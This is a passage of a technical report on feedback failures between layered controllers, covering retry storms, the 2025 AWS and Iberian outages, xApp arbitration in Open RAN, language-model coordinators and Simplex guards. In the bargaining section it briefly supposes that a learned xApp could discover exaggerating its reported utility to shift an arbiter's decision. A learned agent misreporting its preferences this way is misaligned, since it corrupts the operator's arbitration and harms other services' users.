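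In one case that supports the recovery condition, a database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered without help once the trigger ended, despite a large trigger and strong amplification. Few operators keep that much capacity idle. As Huang and colleagues explain, a database that can handle 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache, a store of recent answers, handles 90% of them. This is far more efficient, but if the cache fails, the database receives ten times the load it can handle. If its answers then time out, nothing refills the cache.

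The Twitter failure involved an application and the layer of software beneath it, which reclaims memory that the application no longer needs. During a load test on a busy day, the application's queue grew and took up more memory. Reclaiming memory then took longer, which slowed the application and lengthened the queue further. Engineers reduced the load three times, but the success rate stayed below its target until they restarted the service.

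The power layer can trigger the failure. In *The Need for Speed and Stability in Data Center Power Capping*, Bhattacharya, Culler and colleagues tested hand-written controllers that slow processors to limit electricity use. They found that a small cut in power could make delays grow without limit and even reduce throughput to zero. In the example, a power limit that slows the processors by a quarter reduces capacity to 75 requests a second, while the load is 80. After about two and a half minutes, waits reach 10 seconds and the retries begin. Half a minute later, lifting the power limit no longer helps. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend combining the power limit with admission control, so that the service accepts only as many requests as its reduced capacity can handle.

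### Parts that are stable alone

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, argue that overload is only a symptom. They give each part of a system a "potential", a number that is zero when the part is in a good state and that the part's own actions never increase. The server's potential is the number of waiting requests beyond what the server can process in one step. The potential of the users' software is the number of unanswered requests above a threshold.

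A system has a metastable fault if its parts form a cycle in which each has an action that can raise the next one's potential, or fail to lower it. For example, the users' software retries requests to get answers, which lengthens the server's queue. The server shortens its queue by answering old retries, which leaves the users' current requests unanswered. The actions that would stabilise each part prevent the other from stabilising.

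Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that a metastable failure requires such a cycle, provided each part can settle once the parts that affect it have settled. But a cycle doesn't always lead to failure, because the outcome depends on the order in which the system does things. If the server in the example answers new requests before retries, the 80 new requests a second fit within its capacity of 100. Their senders get answers on time and don't retry, so the overload disappears without turning users away. Waiting longer before each successive retry also works, but makes some users wait.

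The second case comes from an internal report at a large gaming platform and involves two layers. A hand-written cluster manager tried to keep a minimum number of machines active. Each active machine regularly sent a "heartbeat" message to show that it was working. If a machine missed its heartbeats, the manager put it to sleep and woke a replacement.

After some machines crashed, the rest became overloaded and began to miss heartbeats. The manager immediately put the machines that missed heartbeats to sleep, but their replacements took longer to wake. In the meantime, even fewer machines shared the work, so more of them missed heartbeats. By the time the replacements woke, the old machines were asleep, so the replacements became overloaded too. The number of active machines kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

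The researchers' remedy changes only the timing. The manager still wakes a replacement at once, but waits before putting the silent machine to sleep:

sleep delay > time to wake a machine + heartbeat timeout.

If waking takes 60 seconds and the timeout is 10, the manager waits more than 70 seconds, so the new machines are working before the old ones leave. The manager's designers don't need to know that overload causes the missed heartbeats, which is useful because engineers often discover such links only after an outage.

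Farahbakhsh and colleagues prove that this manager recovers from any temporary set of crashes, assuming that machines stop being overloaded as soon as enough are active and that messages about state changes get through. They tested a model of the incident, not the platform's software. Even so, 1,000 simulated runs of the original design took about three minutes and clearly showed the oscillation, so an engineer could have found it before deployment.

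Haeberlen's *Modeling Metastability* (2025) proposes a simple model for finding out whether a system has such bad states. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing theory, simulation and emulated services to predict the conditions that make a service vulnerable. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that one such method treats a system's next state as independent of its history, even though the history held in queues and timers keeps these failures going.

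### A placement policy without its limits

The controllers in these cases were hand-written. In *HELIOS*, Ding and Wang (2026) studied a policy that a language model developed by trial and error. They simulated 200 services running on machines rented from AWS, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. All three offer "spot" machines at a large discount, but can take them back at any time.

The language model wrote short programs that decide where each service runs and when it moves. A simulator scored 19 programs over five rounds, and the model used the scores to write better ones. The winning program, about 40 lines long, then runs without the language model. Four limits restrict it:

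- Premium services, about 30% of the total, may not use spot machines.
- At most 5% of services may move in any five-minute step.
- A service must stay on a machine for 30 minutes before it moves, and must wait another 30 minutes after a move.
- A machine may accept a service only if it has room for nearly the service's peak demand.

At ordinary interruption rates, removing the limits cut the three-day bill by 70%, from $723 to $218, with almost no change in reliability. Ding and Wang then raised the interruption rate. The table averages two runs at each rate. "Downtime" is the share of time that premium services were unavailable or on an overloaded machine.

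| Interruption rate | Cost with limits | Downtime with limits | Cost without limits | Downtime without limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | $731 | 0.17% | $219 | 0.18% |
| 4 times | $691 | 0.17% | $146 | 0.16% |
| 10 times | $1,412 | 0.17% | $825 | 97.68% |

The interruptions themselves explain little of the collapse. At ten times the ordinary rate, a spot machine from Azure, the cheapest provider, lasts about 17 hours on average. An interruption takes a service down for about 10 minutes, which comes to 1% of the time. Ding and Wang describe two problems that compounded each other: premium services were running on spot machines that kept disappearing, and the program's own migration rule, no longer held back by the limits, kept moving services. They don't trace individual moves or measure each problem's share of the damage, but their published formulas and prices suggest the following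 steps:

1. Without limits, the program places premium services on spot machines, because they are cheapest. Its placement formula for premium services ignores the risk of interruption, which never mattered while the limits kept these services off spot machines.
2. The migration rule does consider the risk. It adds a charge for interruptions to the spot price, and moves a service if the total exceeds the price of an ordinary machine.
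3. At ten times the ordinary rate, an Azure spot processor costs 5.4 cents an hour including this charge, while an ordinary one costs 4.2. The migration rule therefore tells every premium service to leave.
4. The placement formula chooses the destination and again prefers a spot machine.
5. Each move takes the service down for 10 minutes. When it arrives, the migration rule tells it to leave again.

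These formulas also explain why there is no warning at four times the ordinary rate. The spot price including the charge is then only 2.4 cents, so the migration rule does nothing. The rule takes effect suddenly at about 7.6 times the ordinary rate. An operator who tested the program at two, three and four times that rate would have seen costs fall and reliability stay the same.

If this explanation is right, the failure is not metastable, because the migration rule would no longer apply once interruptions became rarer, and the moves would stop. The simulation doesn't test this, since the higher rate apparently lasted for the whole run. It does show how two rules in one program can turn a 1% problem into almost complete downtime.

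The comparison also puts the program at some disadvantage, because the simulator had always scored it with the limits in place. A program developed without them might have learned to keep premium services on ordinary machines. But an operator who removes a limit to save money will usually keep the program that was trained with it.

Ding and Wang's penalty of $5 for each premium service that is unavailable for five minutes gives a rough idea of what the limits are worth. Three days at ten times the ordinary rate would cost about $250,000. Removing the limits saves about $500 in an ordinary three-day period, so it is worthwhile only if such an episode happens less often than about once every four years.

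The limits did not make every program safe. Two of the 19 candidates tried to empty lightly used machines by moving their services elsewhere. Since almost every machine was lightly used by this measure, the services landed on machines that were about to be emptied too. In the worse case, the simulator recorded 2,052 moves and services were failing 61% of the time, even with all the limits in force. The limits kept the simulation running long enough to give this program a very poor score, and the search rejected it.

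### The AWS outage of October 2025

On the night of October 19, 2025, Amazon's cloud service lost access to DynamoDB, one of its main databases, in its Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the trigger to two copies of a program that updates network addresses. One copy checked that its plan was the newest, but it ran so slowly that the other copy applied a newer plan first. The slow copy then overwrote the newer plan with its own, older plan, which the other copy deleted in a routine clean-up, leaving the database without any address.

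Engineers restored the addresses at 2:25 a.m., after about two and a half hours. But the main disruption lasted until 2:20 p.m., and some customers' data clusters stayed unavailable until early the next morning. The layers above the database caused much of the delay.

The first problem was in the system that manages physical servers. It holds a "lease" on each server, which it must renew every few minutes, and it can start new virtual machines only on servers with a valid lease. Renewal depends on the database, so leases had been expiring during the outage. When the database returned, the system tried to renew a huge number of them at once. As in the retry example, the attempts took so long that they timed out before they finished. Each timeout added another attempt to the queue, a state AWS calls "congestive collapse".

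Engineers had no established procedure for this state. At 4:14 a.m., after trying other measures, they limited incoming work and restarted some of the managers to clear their queues. All leases were valid again by 5:28, three hours after the trigger had ended.

New machines could then start, but the system that sets up their network connections had a large backlog. The load balancers put new machines into service before their connections were ready. The machines failed their health checks, left service, passed the next check and came back. These alternating results overloaded the health-checking system. Its delays triggered an automatic response that took whole groups of machines out of service, including healthy ones. Engineers stopped these removals at 9:36 by switching off the automatic response. The network backlog lasted until 10:36, so it is unclear whether this second loop would have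 continued without the backlog.

AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way. It is also changing the network system to adjust how much work it accepts based on how much is already waiting.

The account shows that timeouts and health checks can keep a large service down after the original fault is repaired. It describes ordinary automation and mentions no learned component, so it can't show whether learned controllers would have done better or worse. But an agent trained on the service's normal operation would probably have had few examples of this state to learn from, since AWS's engineers had no procedure for it.

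### The Iberian blackout of April 2025

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power from the grid. Restoring power took 12 hours in Portugal and 16 in Spain, according to the trade site Digital Substation. The controllers involved were fixed protection settings, hand-written rules and human operators, not learned agents.

Before the blackout, power had been oscillating across the grid, and the French and Spanish operators took agreed steps to damp the oscillations. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, concludes that these steps worked but also raised the voltage. The steps reduced the flow through some power lines, and a lightly loaded line tends to raise voltage. The voltage was still within its permitted range at this point.

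Operators can lower the voltage with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of the reactors because voltage had been low during the oscillations. Operators switch reactors by hand, which takes time. At 12:32, about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was connected, and operators could not connect the rest before the grid collapsed.

Generators can absorb reactive power too. Many of Spain's wind and solar plants did so in fixed proportion to their output, regardless of the voltage. If such a plant halved its output, it halved its absorption, which pushed the voltage up. Some conventional power stations were also absorbing less than the rules required.

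The loop that sustained the failure came from equipment that disconnects generators to protect them when the voltage is too high. A disconnected generator stops absorbing reactive power, so the voltage rises for the others. Spain's upper limit on permitted voltage made this more likely because it was close to the voltage at which generators disconnect.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | Generators producing 355 megawatts disconnect in Granada |
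| 12:33:16 | 727 megawatts disconnect in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 megawatts disconnect in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The main power lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The first three losses total about 2,000 megawatts, or 8% of Spain's demand, which Digital Substation puts at 25,638 megawatts. The grid's emergency plan then disconnected customers automatically, as it would in a power shortage, but this could not stop a collapse caused by high voltage.

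Spain's grid operator and the European panel emphasise different causes. Red Eléctrica's *The SO presents its report* (June 2025) blamed generators that had disconnected incorrectly and others that had not followed the rules on voltage control. The panel's report, ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026), also found that some generators had departed from the requirements, but it attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including gaps in the rules for voltage control. Both reports call for better voltage control. The panel's explanation accounts for more of the evidence, since plants that kept to a fixed ratio and manually switched reactors would have responded poorly to a fast rise in voltage even if everyone had followed the rules.

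The Iberian blackout was a rapid cascade, while a metastable service keeps running in a degraded state, but both involve a feedback loop in which each part's sensible response makes matters worse for the others. The blackout also shows that correcting one problem can use up the safety margin for another. An agent rewarded only for damping oscillations could do the same, though the blackout provides no evidence on how learned agents behave.

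### Failures between systems that each work correctly

Some failures between layers happen without overload. Tang, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Fail through the Cracks*, studied cases in which two systems each follow their own specification but make different assumptions about each other. They attribute 11 of 55 public incidents at Google, Microsoft and AWS to this cause. The median duration was 106 minutes, and the longest lasted 19 hours. Eight of the 11 spread to other services.

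One Google incident began when engineers removed a monitor from the system that identifies users. The removed monitor reported a usage of zero. The system that assigns computing resources treated this as the expected load and cut the identification system's share, which disrupted YouTube and Gmail. A controller makes a similar error when it mistakes a slowed server for an idle one, but here the reading of zero could mean either no usage or no monitoring.

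Incident reports usually leave out such details, so Tang and colleagues also examined 120 cases from seven widely used open-source systems. About half involved data that one system wrote and another misread. Roughly a third involved settings or monitoring, and the rest involved control decisions such as allocating machines.

A control failure between the data-processing program Flink and the resource manager YARN repeated the autoscaler's mistake from the start of this report. Flink requested containers, which are isolated shares of a machine, from YARN and allowed half a second for them to arrive. When YARN took longer, Flink requested all the outstanding containers again, along with more. The total passed 4,000 requests, which overloaded YARN and slowed it further.

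In 42% of the cases, developers responded by adding a check or improving error handling. Tang and colleagues found that such repairs commonly leave the fragile interaction in place. The survey covers hand-written systems and excludes failures caused only by programs competing for the same hardware, so its 20% figure understates the share of failures that arise between layers. Learned agents might add to these failures, because no specification lists the behaviour they rely on from neighbouring components.

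### Attacks that exploit adaptation

An attacker can supply the trigger. In an ordinary denial-of-service attack, the attacker has to keep a system overloaded for as long as the damage is to last. Against a vulnerable system, a brief load may be enough, because the system's own retries or protective responses prolong the damage. A "reduction-of-quality attack" uses short, repeated loads to keep a controller adjusting, so that the system performs badly without going down completely. Against an autoscaler, such loads can make users wait while new machines start and make the operator pay for machines that are no longer needed by the time they are ready. The low average traffic also makes the attack harder to detect.

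The measures that prevent accidental failures also help against attacks. Strict limits on retries reduce the damage a burst can do, and serving new requests first prevents old ones from crowding them out. Limits on how fast a controller may remove capacity, like the one AWS is adding, keep it from overreacting. Operators can also limit how much of the service any one customer may use. Each measure has a drawback. For example, a controller that responds cautiously to an attack also responds slowly to a real surge.

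An attacker can also exploit a learned agent that keeps training while in operation, because the attacker's traffic becomes part of the agent's training data. The agent might learn to keep too many machines running, or to ignore a kind of surge that later comes from real demand.

Proofs of recovery offer only partial protection. The proof for the redesigned cluster manager, for example, assumes that shocks are temporary. An attacker can violate that assumption by sending a new burst whenever the system is about to settle.

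## Arbitration and joint control

Operators have two main ways to coordinate controllers that disturb one another. They can keep the controllers separate and add an arbiter, which settles conflicts between their decisions. Or they can use joint control, in which one agent, or a team trained together, makes the decisions for several layers. Open RAN, where unrelated companies supply the xApps, has become the main testing ground for both.

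### What xApps lose when they run together

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) measured the harm on Colosseum, a test system that connects real radios through an emulated environment, here part of Rome. A base station divided 50 blocks of spectrum among three slices, which are shares of the network reserved for different kinds of traffic. Adding a second xApp with a similar goal cut broadband users' throughput by 16.4% compared with the first xApp alone, and adding one with an opposed goal cut it by 31.8%. In the paper's opening example, an xApp that maximises throughput ran alongside one that saves energy. Throughput fell by about half, yet the network used more blocks than it did with the energy-saving xApp alone, so neither xApp reached its goal.

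Every 250 milliseconds, each of these xApps drew a random allocation close to its own preferred value. They were not learned and did not respond to the network. Part of the throughput loss therefore comes from compromise between the preferred values. If one xApp's preferred value for a slice is 40 blocks and another's is 5, any value in between gives less throughput than 40. But throughput fell by a larger percentage than the number of blocks, which dropped by 8.6% in the first case and 26% in the second, so the constant switching may also have reduced throughput.

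The same study also profiled three xApps that had learned to pursue a shared goal by adjusting different settings. It concluded that they would conflict little, because they behaved and performed similarly when each ran alone. This is weak evidence, because two copies of one autoscaler would look identical in such a comparison but would be unstable together if each corrected 0.6 of the same outdated error reading.

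Cinemre, Mahmoodi and Farzaneh (2025), in *xApp Conflict Mitigation with Scheduler*, found that learned xApps with the same goal can interfere with each other. In their simulation of four radio units and 16 users, one xApp set the transmission power and another assigned blocks to users. Both had learned to maximise the data sent, but each had trained while the other resource was divided equally. When they ran together, for example, the power xApp sometimes gave power to blocks that had no user. Running both lowered performance by 5% when traffic was light and users moved slowly, and by 16% when traffic was heavy and users moved fast.

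*Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN* (Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues, 2025) tested two hand-written xApps with phones on a real radio link. Every 10 seconds, the xApps divided blocks between two slices. One gave the priority slice a larger share when it had more phones, and the other always split the blocks evenly. With one phone in each slice, both xApps requested 50% for the priority slice. When a third phone joined that slice, the first xApp's request rose to 58%. In one run, another phone's throughput then swung between about 10 and 24 megabits per second. An 8-point disagreement is too small to explain that swing, so the repeated changes themselves probably disrupted the connection.

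The main methods for settling such conflicts differ in what they decide and when.

| Method | What it decides | When it acts | Conflicts in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | Which request to reject | When a conflict occurs | Direct only |
| Bargaining | A compromise value for the setting | When a conflict occurs | Direct only |
| Learned scheduler | Which xApps may run | Every second | Indirect |
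| Performance prediction | Which xApps to combine, and how often each should act | Mainly before deployment | Direct only |

### Fixed priority

Sultana and colleagues repeated their experiment with an arbiter that checks every xApp's message before it reaches the base station. The arbiter needs only the messages and a ranking of the xApps. If two messages in force at the same time target the same slice, it rejects the one from the lower-ranked xApp.

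Throughput had a standard deviation of 2.96 megabits per second in ten runs without the arbiter and 0.65 in ten runs with it, a reduction of 78%. Average throughput was slightly higher with the arbiter, at 15.1 megabits per second compared with 14.2, but individual runs ranged from 10.7 to 17.6, so chance could explain the difference.

In effect, the arbiter switched off the even-split xApp whenever the two disagreed. This works well if one goal always matters more, but a fixed ranking cannot account for circumstances, such as whether a cell's weakest user has a stronger signal than they need.

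The test covered only direct conflicts. Cinemre and colleagues say the framework behind it can also detect indirect conflicts if someone lists, or a model learns, which settings affect the same part of the network. The arbiter then also needs an estimate of how each choice would affect performance.

### Bargaining between xApps

An arbiter can also look for a value that both xApps can accept. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2023), in *Conflict Management in the Near-RT-RIC of Open RAN*, proposed the following procedure for a direct conflict:

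1. The arbiter asks each xApp for its performance measures and the range of values it wants for the setting. It also obtains the operator's current weight for each xApp.
2. It lists sample values between the lowest and the highest that either xApp wants.
3. For each sample value, it estimates each xApp's utility, a number for how well that value serves the xApp's goal.
4. It chooses the value with the largest product of utilities.

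Suppose a throughput xApp and an energy-saving xApp have conflicting goals for s, the share of blocks to use. If their utilities are s and 1 − s, the product s·(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.5. The sum of the utilities is 1 for every share, so maximizing it would not favor any share over another. Maximizing the product also avoids leaving either xApp with zero utility, because the product would then be zero.

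The same property makes the method unsuitable when one xApp must take precedence. A standard remedy is to raise each utility to the power of its weight. If throughput has three times the weight of the other utility, the product s³·(1 − s) is largest at s = 0.75. A later version, QACM, instead adds a minimum level of service for each xApp.

The arbiter also depends on predictions of how each value would affect performance, which are hard to make in a changing radio network. *Predicting Conflict Impact on Performance in O-RAN* (Brach del Prever, Mohamadi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 2023 study tested bargaining only in a theoretical scenario.

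If the xApps supply their own utilities, one can shift the outcome by exaggerating. Suppose the energy saver's vendor reports a utility of 0.4 − s for shares below 0.4 and zero for larger shares. The product s·(0.4 − s) is largest at s = 0.2, so the exaggeration moves the outcome from 50% of the blocks to 20%. An xApp that learned while bargaining could discover this strategy by trial and error, even if nobody at the vendor intended it.

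### A learned scheduler

Cinemre and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an arbiter to maximise the total data sent. The arbiter decides only which xApps may run and never changes their requests. Once a second, it receives the users' average speed, the amount of arriving traffic and the latest performance. It needs no access to the xApps' internal workings, and the xApps don't have to be retrained.

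The first version could activate the power xApp, the block xApp or both. When it switched an xApp off, that xApp's last setting stayed in force. This version worked better than running both xApps all the time, but worse than running either one alone. One likely reason is that old settings quickly become unsuitable when users move at up to 50 metres a second.

For both power and blocks, the second version could choose either the learned xApp or a simple rule that divided the resource equally. This gave the best results of all, better than either learned xApp alone. Each xApp had trained with the other resource divided equally, so the simple rules let the scheduler recreate the conditions an xApp had trained in.

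Of the four methods, only this one was tested on learned xApps and an indirect conflict. But the test used two xApps, one goal and a simulated network. Adding an xApp would require retraining the scheduler, and 20 xApps that can each be on or off have about a million combinations.

### Predicting conflicts before deployment

PACIFISTA tries to keep incompatible xApps off the network in the first place:

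1. Run each xApp alone in a test environment, under each set of conditions that matters, and record its settings and the resulting performance.
2. For every pair, calculate a severity between 0 and 1 from how much their performance records differ.
3. Deploy all xApps that have no conflict.
4. Go through the others in order of priority, and add each one only if its severity with every xApp already deployed is within the operator's tolerance.

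With a tolerance of 0.25, the first xApp in the study could share the network only with the xApp most similar to it, at a conflict severity of 0.21. A tolerance of 0.5 would also allow the xApps at 0.33 and 0.35, but not the opposed xApp at 0.59. In principle, the method covers every class of conflict for which the operator knows the dependencies. But it compares xApps in pairs, so it can miss a problem that arises only when three interact, and the severity score doesn't predict performance.

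The 2026 study by Brach del Prever and colleagues adds such a forecast for direct conflicts. When two xApps write to the same setting, the latest value applies until the next message. An xApp that writes more often therefore controls the setting for more of the time. If xApp i acts every τᵢ seconds, its weight is

wᵢ = (1/τᵢ) / Σ(1/τⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the xApps. The predicted distribution of any measurement is the weighted average of the distributions recorded when each xApp ran alone. Suppose an energy saver acts every 2 seconds and a throughput xApp every 10. Their weights are 5/6 and 1/6. If users get at least 1.5 megabits per second 60% of the time under the first and 90% under the second, the prediction for the pair is 65%.

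When xApps write to a shared setting can matter more than how often they do. If two xApps each write once a second, but one always writes 0.2 seconds after the other, the later one controls the setting 80% of the time. If the gap is very small, the earlier one has almost no influence.

The team tested the method on two xApps with three timing combinations. The largest gap between the predicted and measured distributions can range from 0, a perfect prediction, to 1. For throughput, this gap was between 0.08 and 0.17, while the two xApps' own distributions differed by 0.34. The prediction for the number of blocks was much worse in one case, with a gap of 0.45. The energy saver changed its allocation only three blocks at a time and also made sure that users' requests were met, so it seldom reached the low allocations it had reached when running alone.

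That error shows the method's main limitation, which is that it assumes each xApp behaves as it would alone. It therefore works best when the xApps hardly react to each other's effects, but the worst failures between layers come from those reactions. The predicted distribution also leaves out the order of events, so it is the same whether a setting switches between 10 and 40 blocks once an hour or once a second, although the faster switching would be far worse for users.

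### One learner for several layers

Joint control is meant to avoid conflicts by training the agents together. *SANet* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with an agent at each of three layers. The application agent predicts what users will want, the network agent predicts traffic, and the physical-layer agent predicts the state of the radio channel. Each agent's model has a private part, which stays with the agent, and a part shared by all three, which runs on a central controller.

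In each round of training, every agent updates its private part using its own data. It then sends the controller a numerical summary of some examples, along with their correct answers, but not the raw data. The controller updates the shared part to reduce a weighted sum of the agents' losses and returns the information each agent needs for its next update.

SANet's objective is a Pareto optimum, a state in which no agent's loss can fall without another's rising. There are usually many such states, and an operator may dislike some of them. For example, a state can be Pareto optimal even if it sacrifices the physical layer completely for a tiny gain in the application layer.

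The weights on the agents' losses determine which agents benefit from training the shared part. Suppose the shared part contains two numbers. Raising the first by a small unit raises agent A's loss by 10 and lowers agent B's by 1. Raising the second by the same amount raises B's loss by 1 and doesn't affect A's. Training lowers each number in proportion to its weighted average effect on the two losses. With weights of 0.5 each, it lowers the first number by 4.5 units and the second by 0.5, so A's loss falls by 45 but B's rises by 4. With weights of 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B, it lowers the numbers by 0.1 and 0.9, so A's loss falls by 1 and B's by 0.8.

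SANet's dynamic version adjusts the weights during training, reducing an agent's weight more when its loss is more sensitive to the shared part. Xiao and colleagues show that with fixed weights, the error caused by conflicting objectives need not shrink however long training lasts. With dynamic weights, it is at most proportional to

1/(ηT) + √(β/η) + η,

where T is the number of rounds, β is the step size for the model and η is the step size for the weights. The middle term shrinks only if β becomes small compared with η, so the weights have to adapt much faster than the model. But a larger η also raises the limit on how far the agents may be from an optimum. If both step sizes shrink at the same rate, the guarantee on conflict error stops improving.

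The team built a prototype with a working radio network and core network. Sharing part of the model improved performance by up to 14.61% over earlier methods, and each agent needed 44.37% as much computation per prediction. Compared with fixed weights, dynamic weights reduced training errors caused by conflicting objectives by up to 83.81%. These gains are evidence about shared predictions, because the prototype's agents predict time series. But three agents could share a model without conflict in training and still take actions that disturb one another in the network.

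Joint control also becomes harder as systems grow, because each added setting multiplies the number of possible combinations. Brach del Prever and colleagues reject a single controller because it would have to manage thousands of network components at once in real time. Joint training reduces the search, but the agents have to exchange more information as their number grows.

A second obstacle is that joint training needs access to every xApp before deployment, and competing vendors have little reason to grant it. Cinemre and colleagues add that Open RAN's rules require vendors to train and validate xApps before deployment, and that nobody can predict which xApps an operator will later combine. One alternative, distillation, trains a single new model to imitate several existing xApps. This takes a lot of recorded data, the new model reproduces their mistakes, and the training may have to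 be repeated when conditions change.

Third, an error can reach every layer at once. In SANet, all three agents' final outputs pass through the shared part of the model, so a bad update there could affect all of them. When agents are separate, a fault in one is not automatically a fault in the others, although its effects can still spread.

Joint control is therefore most practical when one organisation owns all the layers, as with the joint database tuner or the cloud agents that Qiu and colleagues trained together. It is usually less practical for an operator that buys xApps from several vendors.

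### Language models as coordinators

A language model can coordinate xApps using written descriptions of them, without access to their code or training. *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN* tests this in the slower layer, where rApp policies decide which xApps run. An operator makes requests, such as keeping video users above 28 megabits per second. The system then works in a loop:

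1. A reasoning agent reads the requests, the catalogue of xApps and the current state of the network. It decides which requests to accept and which xApps should serve them.
2. Ordinary software deploys the choice and measures performance for 120 seconds.
3. If any target is missed, a diagnosis agent looks for the cause and identifies the xApps it suspects.
4. The reasoning agent tries again with this information, up to ten attempts in total.

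The researchers simulated ten cases with 17 xApps, most of them learned, and ran each case five times. "Compliant" in the table means that every accepted request and every existing service met its targets.

| System | Compliant cases (of 10) | New requests accepted | Attempts per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9.0 | 15.4 | 2.16 |
| GPT-OSS 120B without diagnosis | 8.4 | 14.2 | 3.28 |
| Qwen 72B | 7.8 | 12.8 | 3.88 |
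| Qwen 72B without diagnosis | 5.2 | 3.2 | 5.76 |
| Screening by cause-and-effect graph | 7 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, tolerance 0.25 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| PACIFISTA, tolerance 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Of the 29 new requests, six were impossible by design. The older methods kept the network compliant mainly by rejecting everything. However, the researchers had to adapt these methods to a task they weren't designed for, and the methods had only one attempt. Much of the language models' advantage may come from being able to retry.

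Each attempt requires 120 seconds of measurement, so an average case, with 2.16 attempts, takes more than four minutes, and ten attempts take 20 minutes. The language model's response time, which the paper does not report, adds to this. The delay is acceptable for deciding which xApps to run, but far too slow for settling a conflict between xApps that act several times a second. Each failed attempt on a live network would also mean that some service missed its target for up to two minutes.

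Reliability depends heavily on the model. In one case with four existing services and four new requests, GPT-OSS succeeded in all five runs and Qwen in only one. The check on the results is lenient because it uses the average over 120 seconds, so a service whose performance swings widely around an acceptable average would pass.

In a small live test, one hand-written xApp limited a phone's data rate, and the system added another to cap how densely the signal encodes data. The catalogue listed them as controlling different settings and affecting different measurements, but both wrote to the same control object in the base station's software. Whenever the first xApp refreshed its own setting, it erased the cap. The diagnosis agent found this cause, but a replacement xApp also failed, and the system rejected the request on its third try. The existing service continued to meet its target.

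This coupling existed only in the software interface, so a map of how radio settings affect performance would not have shown it. The coordinator also discards its record of failures once a request is settled, so it could try the same combination again later.

### The arbiter's own control loop

An arbiter that responds to measurements is itself a controller and can add its own oscillation. Fixed priority largely avoids this because the ranking never changes. An arbiter that switches between xApps is riskier, even if each xApp is stable on its own.

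Suppose xApp A moves all the waiting work from cell 2 to cell 1, where the transfers double it, and clears cell 1 in the next step. xApp B does the same in the opposite direction. Either xApp alone clears any backlog within two steps. But if an arbiter always activates the xApp that moves work out of the crowded cell, the backlog grows. With A active, a backlog of 10 in cell 2 becomes 20 in cell 1. The arbiter then switches to B, and the backlog becomes 40 in cell 2. When it switches back to A, the backlog becomes 80 in cell 1. If the arbiter had to keep each xApp active for at least two steps, the backlog would disappear.

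Arbiters therefore need the same separation of timescales as other nested loops. Cinemre and colleagues' scheduler decides once every ten xApp steps, and the language-model coordinator waits two minutes. Neither study measured how long the xApps take to settle after a switch, so it is unclear whether these intervals would be long enough in other systems.

The scheduler's policy can also be difficult to learn. The first version performed worse than a single xApp, although it could apparently have matched that xApp by always choosing it, since the other resource started out equally divided. The scheduler at least had a stable environment to learn in, because its xApps were frozen. That would change if vendors replaced or retrained them.

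An arbiter can limit these effects by intervening less. *Cost-Aware Conflict Triage for xApp Control Conflicts in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) describes an arbiter that estimates the drawbacks and benefits of acting on each conflict, then tolerates it, postpones the decision or intervenes. In simulations with four xApps, it intervened in 19.8% of conflicts, postponed 66.8% and tolerated the rest. The average net benefit per intervention was 0.132, or 3.9 times that of always intervening. If only the 19.8% count as interventions, though, the total benefit per 100 conflicts is about 2.6 with this method and 3.4 with constant intervention. The method's advantage would then be fewer changes to the network, not a greater total benefit. Fewer interventions do not always mean worse results, however. In a later test by Wadud and colleagues, a related confidence-aware method needed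 30% fewer interventions than fixed priority and also improved the performance measures involved.

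## Runtime guards and tests of the whole system

Arbitration and joint control try to make the agents' decisions compatible. Operators can also accept that a learned agent will sometimes be wrong and limit the damage with a guard, a simple trusted component that restricts or overrides the agent's actions. The limits on Ding and Wang's cloud placement program were such a guard, and they more than tripled its bill under normal conditions. A practical guard therefore has to add little to everyday costs while still working reliably in a crisis.

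### Handing control to a simpler controller

The best-known design is Simplex, developed for systems whose high-performance controllers lacked the necessary safety guarantees. An advanced controller, which may be learned, normally runs the system. A simpler baseline controller performs less well but is provably safe. A decision module monitors the system and hands control to the baseline before the system reaches a state in which the baseline could no longer keep it safe.

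The module has to switch early enough. Suppose a cluster's power supply fails above 1,000 kilowatts. The hardware allows a learned scheduler to raise consumption by at most 30 kilowatts a second. The module checks once a second, and the baseline needs 2 seconds to stop the rise. The module then has to switch at

1,000 − 30 × (1 + 2) = 910 kilowatts.

This calculation holds however badly the scheduler behaves, because it uses only the fastest rise that the hardware allows.

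If a second cluster with its own learned scheduler and guard is connected to the same supply, the two clusters can together raise consumption by 60 kilowatts a second. If both guards still switch at 910 kilowatts, consumption can reach 1,090 before either baseline takes effect. Each guard is correct for the system its designers analysed, but the two fail when they operate together. Either both thresholds have to drop to 820 kilowatts, or each cluster needs a fixed share of the supply.

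Belter and Głąbowski describe the Distributed Simplex Architecture, which extends this approach to several agents. Each agent runs its own guard, and the local guarantees together imply that the whole system is safe. They consider this much harder than guarding one controller, and mobile networks make it harder still, because the controllers are developed by different companies and run at different speeds.

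Simplex also needs a safe baseline, which some systems lack. Slowing the processors reliably reduces power consumption, but an overloaded AI service has no equally simple fallback. Rejecting every request would protect the machines but break all of the service's contracts.

### Reserved capacity in an AI service

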